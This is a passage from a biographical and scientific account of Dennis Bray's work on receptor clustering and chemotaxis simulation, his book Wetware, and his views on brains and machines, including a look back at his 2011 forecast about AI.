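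Microscopists had found that many of a bacterium's receptors gather in a patch at the end of the cell. In *Receptor clustering as a cellular mechanism to control sensitivity* (1998), Bray, Levin and Morton-Firth proposed that a receptor that binds aspartate also switches its neighbours, so that one molecule of aspartate has a much larger effect.

A simple illustration, which is not the paper's own calculation, shows the size of the gain. Suppose each receptor has a probability *p* of having bound aspartate, and each binding also switches *n* neighbours. A receptor escapes only if it and *n* others are all empty, so the share affected is about

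1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺¹

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 35, this comes to 3.5 per cent, against 0.1 per cent if the receptors act alone. At higher concentrations, clustering makes changes harder to detect. When *p* = 0.1 the share is already 97.7 per cent, and doubling *p* to 0.2 raises it only to 99.97 per cent. If the receptors acted alone, the same doubling would raise the share from 10 to 20 per cent, a change that is easy to detect.

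The paper's own estimates for 2,000 aspartate receptors show the same trade. "Receptors switched" includes the one that binds.

| Arrangement | Receptors switched per binding | Lowest detectable (micromolar) | Highest detectable (micromolar) | Highest ÷ lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All separate | 1 | 0.22 | 730 | 3,300 |
| All clustered | 10 | 0.019 | 4.2 | 220 |
| All clustered | 100 | 0.002 | 0.33 | 165 |
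| Half separate, half clustered | 100 in the cluster | 0.004 | 360 | 90,000 |
| Clustered at low concentrations, separate at high | 100, falling to 1 | 0.002 | 730 | 365,000 |

The lower limits are easy to check. The paper takes the smallest detectable fall in the receptors' total output to be 17.5 units, where a fully active receptor gives one unit. A resting receptor is active 4.8 per cent of the time, so 17.5 ÷ 0.048, or about 365, receptors must switch off. The concentration that fills *n* of *N* receptors is *K*d × *n*/(*N* − *n*), where *K*d, the concentration that half fills them, is 1 micromolar. If each binding switches off one receptor, the limit is therefore 0.22 micromolar. If each binding switches off 100, fewer than four receptors need to bind, and the limit is just under 0.002 micromolar.

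The notes to the paper's table appear to misstate the activity each receptor loses in the calculation of the lower limit. They give 0.95, which would put the threshold at about 9 nanomolar without clustering. The printed lower limits follow from 0.048 and the printed upper limits from 0.95, so the apparent error does not affect the results.

Bray and his co-authors widened the range by having the cell keep both kinds of receptor or, better, break up its clusters as the concentration rises. The last row of the table spans more than five powers of ten, about the same as in real cells. The upper limit for real cells was uncertain, however, because the team estimated it from experiments with a related chemical that binds about a hundred times more weakly. They suggested that the methylating enzyme CheR might hold neighbouring receptors together, and predicted that clustering, or the spread of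 activity, would be weakest in cells adapted to high concentrations.

### Tests of the idea

The 1998 paper was a calculation and did not explain how one receptor could switch another. In 1999, Bray and the physicist Thomas Duke published a lattice model in which each receptor is more likely to be active if its neighbours are. Physicists use the same mathematics, the Ising model, to describe magnets. In biology, the lattice model became known as conformational spread.

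The most direct test came much later, when Keegstra, Avgidis and colleagues (2026) used a fluorescent signal to follow CheA's activity in single living cells, in *Spontaneous switching in a protein signalling array reveals near-critical cooperativity*. They removed the adaptation enzymes and left one type of receptor, so that nothing else would hide the array's own behaviour. In 204 of 1,414 cells with the aspartate receptor, activity jumped between almost fully on and almost fully off with no attractant present. It stayed in one state for about 47 seconds on average and took around five seconds to switch. Cells with one visible cluster mostly had one or two levels of activity, while those with two clusters typically had three or more, as expected if each cluster switches as a block.

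Thousands of molecules cannot keep switching together like this unless they influence one another. Keegstra and colleagues calculated from the timing that the coupling between neighbours was within 3 per cent of the critical strength at which an Ising lattice starts to order. The senior author, Thomas Shimizu, had built chemotaxis simulations in Bray's group, so the test was not done by outsiders, but the switching is plain in the recordings. It appeared in stripped-down mutants. In normal cells, the mix of receptor types and the adaptation system steady the array, which reduces its gain somewhat but keeps its response fast.

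Researchers now broadly agree that coupling between signalling units produces the array's cooperativity, but they disagree about the details. In the 2026 experiment, the downward switches took slightly longer than the upward ones, which a simple Ising model cannot explain. Hathcock, Yu and Tu (2023), in *Time-reversal symmetry breaking in the chemosensory array*, attribute this kind of asymmetry to the combined effect of the coupling and energy-consuming reactions inside each unit. Researchers also disagree about how precisely a cell must set the coupling. Being near a critical point greatly increases an array's gain, but something must keep the array there. *Lattice ultrasensitivity amplifies signals in E. coli without fine-tuning* (2024) offers a rival explanation of the gain that does not have this requirement.

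The 1998 solution to the range problem has held up less well than the coupling. In the model that Hathcock, Zheng and Tu present in *A structure-based model of the bacterial chemosensory array* (2026), attractant pushes each unit towards "off" and methyl groups push it back towards "on". Adaptation can therefore return the array to the middle of its range, where it is sensitive, without breaking it up. The idea that a cell might adjust the coupling itself has survived in another form. Extra CheW forms rings in the gaps of the lattice, and earlier experiments had shown that cells able to adapt respond to lower concentrations when they have more CheW. In the model, this happens because the rings strengthen the coupling. Hathcock, Zheng and Tu suggest that cells might use CheW to tune their sensitivity over long periods.

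### Simulating single molecules, and the 2006 award

The early programs treated the amount of each protein as a smoothly changing concentration. That is a poor approximation when a cell has few copies of a molecule, and it becomes unwieldy when each molecule can take many forms. A receptor complex with ten sites that can each be in two states has 1,024 possible forms, and a conventional model needs an equation for each. Carl Morton-Firth, working with Bray, wrote a stochastic simulator called StochSim that represents every molecule separately. It repeatedly picks molecules at random and uses a random number to decide whether they react, so it has to track only the forms that occur. It also produces the random fluctuations that make one bacterium behave differently from its identical neighbour.

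StochSim did not at first track the positions of molecules, but later versions could place receptors on a lattice. In 2004 Steven Andrews and Bray described the method behind Smoldyn, a program that gives each molecule a position and simulates its random movement through a cell. Bray's group used Smoldyn to follow CheYp from the receptors to the motors.

These programs covered signalling and took the cell's stock of proteins as given. A later paper, *A Multi-Scale Approach to Modeling E. coli Chemotaxis* (Agmon and Spangler, 2020), joins separate models of metabolism, gene activity, receptors and flagella. Its simulated bacteria therefore have to make the proteins they swim with, and they can also grow and divide.

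In November 2006 Bray won the Microsoft European Science Award, worth 250,000 euros and given by the Royal Society and the French Académie des Sciences. Lab News reported that he hoped to show that a sufficiently rich and accurate simulation could serve as a surrogate organism, allowing experiments that were impossible with existing equipment. His own results show both the promise and the difficulty of this approach. The 1993 model was most useful where it failed, but Bray and his colleagues could recognise those failures only because other people had measured real bacteria. He wrote about the limits of modelling again in a 2015 paper.

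## Wetware and his views on brains and machines, 2009 to 2026

Bray's simulations dealt with one behaviour of one bacterium. In *Wetware* (2009), he argued more broadly that the chemistry inside every living cell is a form of computation, which allows a creature with no nerves to hunt, flee and find food. He used "wetware" to mean the molecular machinery that does the computing.

### Behaviour without nerves

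In the first chapter of *Wetware*, part of which appears on the book's Barnes & Noble page, Bray describes looking through a microscope at a sample from a termite's gut, prepared by his colleague Bill Grimstone, a Cambridge zoologist. The sample contained single cells so large and busy that they looked as if cogs might be driving them. Bray knew in broad terms how their flagella worked and what chemicals they contained, but none of that told him what the cells were doing or why. He complains that biologists have taken cells apart and labelled the pieces but will not ask what a cell senses or what matters to it.

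His first example is memory in *E. coli*, which he demonstrates as follows:

1. In a drop of water, about 20 per cent of the bacteria are tumbling at any moment.
2. The experimenter adds a little aspartate, spread evenly. Almost all the cells stop tumbling, although no direction is now better than another.
3. Over the next minute or so the tumbling returns to 20 per cent. Someone who looked for the first time now could not tell that the cells were sitting in aspartate.
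4. The experimenter removes the aspartate, and nearly every cell starts tumbling at once.

The last step shows that the cells had kept a record of the aspartate, even though their swimming no longer revealed it. The methyl groups on their receptors hold this record. Bray calls this short-term memory in a colloquial sense, but he says it is not learning, because a bacterium always does the same thing in the same circumstances.

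In a review of *Wetware* for the journal *Cell*, Ideker (2009), a systems biologist in San Diego, reports that Bray likens an amoeba's internal states to hunger, curiosity and fatigue. Bray doubts that such complicated behaviour can be entirely hard-wired, and proposes that the amoeba has an internal model of its surroundings.

A model in this sense can be implicit and need not resemble a picture. The computer scientist Fernando Pereira, in *Dennis Bray's "Wetware"* (2019), quotes a passage in which Bray says that a cell's circuits contain "implicitly, the probability of certain life-changing events", so that the cell can predict them. For example, a bacterium that keeps swimming in one direction because the last few seconds brought more food will do well only if food usually keeps increasing that way for a few seconds more. Natural selection has built that regularity into the bacterium's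 reaction rates.

### Circuits without wires

The parts of these circuits are the switching proteins of Bray's 1995 review, and diffusion again takes the place of wires. Ideker compares the diffusing molecules to mobile-phone masts because each can reach anything in the cell that can bind it. The molecules' shapes therefore determine the connections, and a mutation that changes a protein's surface can add or remove one. Molecules also collide at random, which makes the connections noisy. Bray uses this noise to explain why cells with the same genes behave as individuals.

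A rough calculation, which is not Bray's, shows why diffusion can carry signals across a bacterium but is too slow for an animal that has to move its legs, which needs nerves. A molecule takes about *x*²/6*D* seconds to diffuse a distance *x*, and *D* is around 10 square micrometres a second for a small protein in a bacterium. Crossing a two-micrometre cell therefore takes about 0.07 seconds, while covering 100 micrometres takes nearly three minutes and a centimetre takes nearly three weeks.

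The parts of a cell also constantly wear out and need replacing, which would ruin most electronic memories. Bray suggests that a complex of proteins can stay in the same active state while its individual members come and go, and so hold a memory for longer than the life of a single cell. This could work if the active members switch each new one into the active shape, much as neighbouring receptors influence one another in his chemotaxis models. The storage capacity is large, since a hundred two-position switches have about 10³⁰ combinations, although a cell can use only those that are stable and affect what it does.

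Bray then extends his earlier comparison with neural networks to the whole collection of switches. As evidence he cites the finding that most single-gene deletions do not noticeably impair a cell's growth, just as a network survives the loss of a unit. Ideker thought this evidence weak. He pointed to experiments by Guri Giaever and colleagues, published in 2008, in which most genes were necessary under some particular stress, though not in a rich broth. A gene needed only under a particular stress is a specialised part, so a cell's ability to grow without it in broth is little evidence that the work is spread over many parts.

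### Reviews of the book

Ideker nevertheless thought Bray's larger message was "right on target". He wrote that biologists tend to draw pathways as sequences, when they are really tangled networks in which the strengths of the connections matter more than the list of them. He wanted more on the large projects that map these networks, on attempts to build a minimal cell, and on biological computing, in which researchers such as Leonard Adleman use DNA to solve mathematical problems.

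Ideker also noticed some careful wording in the preface, where Bray insists that single cells are not sentient or aware "in the same way that we are". Ideker called this "perhaps slightly sneaky" because it leaves room for cells to be aware in some other way, and he read the book as placing consciousness on a continuum. That reading fits the first chapter, in which Bray asks where among the dissected parts of a cell one would find sensation or volition. But it is Ideker's interpretation, and the book's argument about computation does not depend on it.

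In a *Chemistry World* review titled *Wetware. A computer in every cell*, Gitterman found the book elegant and readable but too dense for one sitting. Martinez Arias defended its central metaphor in 2012. He expected the comparison to computers to irritate some computing enthusiasts but thought they would be missing the point, since Bray makes clear that a cell is not hardware in the human sense. He most wanted biologists to pursue the idea of diffusion as the counterpart of a machine's cables.

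Pereira recommended the book to anyone puzzled by the likenesses between living things and computers. He said that much had happened since in both fields and that he did not agree with all of the book, but did not say where he disagreed. He picked out a passage in which Bray compares what neural networks do to "the tapping of a tin drum" beside the symphony orchestra of natural environments. In another, Bray warns that if a cell's chemistry is only a "historical ragbag" of accidental interactions, it will be no more predictable than the weather. This worry became more prominent in Bray's later writing.

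### Whether a cell is a computer

In *Brains as Computers* (2022), the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues against describing brains as computers. He defines a computer as a thing that someone can program, and a program as a set of explicit instructions that fully specify in advance what the thing will do. By these definitions, anyone who says that a brain is literally a computer must identify its program and show how that program can change arbitrarily.

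Brette considers and rejects several candidates for the brain's program and its programmer. He argues that the strengths of the connections between neurons cannot be the program, because a program needs fixed hardware to run it and everything in a brain changes. Evolution cannot be the programmer, because natural selection keeps random changes that happen to help, and nobody writes instructions with a goal in view. Nor does the brain program itself by learning, because learning follows its own rules; a cat, for example, cannot program itself to play chess. A network of simple units can compute any function if someone sets the connections correctly, but Brette answers that a heap of transistors can too if someone wires it up, and nobody calls the heap a computer. He repeats the argument in a 2026 book and adds, in *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*, that the genome does not contain the connection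 strengths that evolution would have to program.

He is writing about brains, but the objection also applies to Bray's cells. Bray and Lay chose the goal themselves when they evolved a small protein circuit on a computer, but no one chooses a goal for a wild bacterium. Bray was aware of part of the problem. According to Gitterman, he points out in *Wetware* that early computer engineers borrowed words such as "memory" from the nervous system. Brette thinks this borrowing explains why it feels so natural to describe the brain as a computer.

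The best reply comes from the Google researcher Agüera y Arcas, who argues in *Is Life a Form of Computation?* that a computer needs no central processor, logic gates or step-by-step program, and that Turing and the mathematician John von Neumann both knew this. Modern computing commonly uses randomness and massive parallelism, which seem to set cells apart. He also says that DNA is literally a program, because a ribosome reads each three-letter code and adds the amino acid it specifies.

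Protein-making meets Brette's definition rather well. A ribosome can translate new sequences, and genetic engineers routinely supply them, so there is a user, a program and a machine to run it. The circuits Bray studied fit the definition less well, because CheA and CheY do not read instructions. An engineer who wants them to do something different has to change the proteins, which amounts to building another circuit. Agüera y Arcas adds that all ways of computing are equivalent, but that is true only of machines that can run any program, and nobody has shown that the chemotaxis pathway is one. The signalling evidence therefore does not fully support the book's subtitle, *A Computer in Every Living Cell*, though it does support Bray's narrower claim that proteins perform the kinds of operation from which engineers build computers.

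Brette would probably ask what "computing" adds even to that. Planets, he says, obey laws without running an algorithm. But a bacterium's record of the recent past can be wrong in a way that a planet's position cannot. A mutant that cannot adjust its methyl groups swims badly because its record no longer matches its surroundings. That seems a good reason to talk about information in bacteria but not in planets.

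In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, the biologist Levin would drop the question of what a cell really is and judge each comparison by what researchers can do with it. Bray's comparison of cells to computers does well by that standard, since his group arrived at the idea of receptor clustering by treating the receptors as an amplifier.

In *Is the cell really a machine?*, the philosopher Nicholson (2019) criticizes a view of the cell that has hardly changed since the 1960s, in which a stored program runs stable molecular machines through fixed steps. He cites *Wetware* as an example. He argues that experiments that follow single molecules show fluid structures and a great deal of chance. This is a reasonable complaint about much of molecular biology but an odd one to make about Bray, whose simulations and book both give chance a large role.

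### Two questions about brains

In March 2011, two years after *Wetware*, Bray wrote a short essay, *Brain vs. Machine*, for a blog about the technological singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will soon overtake human intelligence and transform the world. In it he separated two questions that people often treat as one.

He first asked how far machines can do the intellectual work that people do, and he was optimistic. Computers still struggled with conversation and vision, and it would be some time before a robot played good tennis or cooked a gourmet dinner, but he thought it rash to call any function permanently out of reach. He agreed that within a decade machines could at least match people in "any specified intellectual task". The exception was sentience, which no one had any idea how to install in a machine.

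He then asked how closely such machines work like a brain, a question on which he thought science was "still in the dark ages". Engineers look for efficient solutions, which are rarely the ones that evolution found, and he considered the likeness between artificial neural networks and living tissue purely superficial. The Blue Brain project, led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, aimed to build a human brain in ten years. Bray called it "fatuous" to represent a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, with a single line of code, because a synapse contains hundreds of kinds of protein. Such a model would also leave out the replacement of molecules, the growth and shrinkage of synapses during learning, and the effects of hormones and blood flow. He argued that a brain also needs years of development and experience, and that without them a network of any size would be "just another electric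 doll".

The point about the single line of code shows that simple models omit a great deal, but not that thinking depends on what they omit. In Bray's own research, leaving out detail mattered in some cases and not in others, and nobody could have known beforehand which omissions would matter. His 1993 model ignored how the receptors were arranged, which did no harm to its results for many of the mutants but made its response to aspartate much too weak.

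In February 2012 Bray contributed to a *Nature* forum on brains and machine intelligence marking the centenary of Turing's birth, along with Rodney Brooks, Demis Hassabis and the computer scientist Amnon Shashua. He began with the victory of IBM's Watson over two human champions in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which he called "a nail in the coffin of human superiority". He wrote that people who want ever more intelligent machines should keep using copper and silicon, but that those who want to reproduce the human brain, with its sense of self, need other materials and designs. Cells are soft, they change chemically as they process information, and they store the past in those changes. The headline, "Brain emulation requires cells", makes a stronger claim than his last sentence, in which he says only that machines made from cell-like parts would "perhaps" be more like us.

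Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years before, wanted researchers to study and copy the brain's algorithms rather than its cells. By algorithms he meant the ways the brain represents the world and works on those representations. Neuroscientists had found grid cells, which help animals navigate, and a hierarchy of layers that processes vision. Such discoveries could suggest new programs, or show that an existing program was a plausible part of a general intelligence.

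Hassabis and Bray were partly answering different questions, since Hassabis wanted to build intelligence and Bray asked what it would take to build a brain. But they also disagree about whether the brain's methods can be used apart from its chemistry. Bray wrote that mind and brain are not separate the way software and hardware are, which is close to what Brette later argued. Bray's argument for new materials is weaker. He reasoned that the microchip may lack something important because nobody knows how to give a machine emotion, creativity or consciousness, but what's missing could just as well be knowledge of what to run on the chip.

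There is also some tension with *Wetware*. If a cell's chemistry is computation, a silicon computer should be able to carry it out, as Bray's simulations did for a small part of a bacterium. He could reply that a whole brain has far too much chemistry to measure and simulate, or that some things a brain does, such as being conscious, are more than computation. His 2011 writing contains elements of both arguments.

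### How much of a bacterium is still unknown

Bray developed the practical objection over the next few years. In January 2014 he spoke at a meeting on biological physics in Oxford, and a physicist in the audience described the talk in the University of Surrey's *The Miseducation of E. Coli* (2014). Bray began with the Blue Brain project, showed that after decades of work biologists still could not completely reverse engineer how *E. coli* detects food, and left his listeners to draw the conclusion about human brains.

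He published the argument in 2015 as "Limits of computational biology", in the journal *In Silico Biology*. The paper uses chemotaxis to argue that biologists are a long way from a complete inventory of the processes of life. The difficulty lies in the many small chemical adjustments by which a cell tunes itself to countless different conditions, rather than in the main pathway. Biologists cannot yet resolve these adjustments or reproduce them on a computer. Bray expects the same uncertainty in every organism, and thinks it matters more in animals like us, where memory, immunity and the growth of an embryo depend on such variations. He calls for much more detailed data and for new methods of computing that can handle as many simultaneous processes as a cell does.

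This position is more cautious than his view in 2006, when he hoped that a good enough simulation could stand in for a living organism. It has held up so far. *E. coli* is among the best-characterised organisms in biology, yet according to *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), its strategies are still not fully understood, with much left to learn, and biochemically detailed simulations are still needed to test a leading account of how well it uses information.

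The argument is less secure when extended from bacteria to brains. Someone could in principle copy a brain by measuring and reproducing its structure, without understanding it. They would still have to decide how much chemical detail to measure, and in chemotaxis it took years of experiments to find out which details mattered.

### The 2011 forecast in late 2026

The decade Bray allowed ended in March 2021, when machines still could not match people in every intellectual task one cared to specify. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the work was at least as good as a human professional's. Even then, more than four years after the deadline, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5 per cent. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable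 5.2. Bray was right about the direction and too early by more than five years, though at the recent pace the remaining gap may close soon. But he wrote only that machines "could" do this, and he may have meant a separate machine for each task, which is easier to achieve than one agent that does whatever a client wants.

The pessimistic half of his essay has held up better. Blue Brain did not produce a human brain in ten years, and machines now do a great deal of intellectual work without anyone having copied the chemistry of a synapse. Bray had expected that machines could do such work without replicating the brain. The test scores have no bearing on his exception for sentience, since an agent can finish a freelance project whether or not it is aware of anything. Bray made all these statements before language models came into wide use, so they are not evidence of what he thinks of them.
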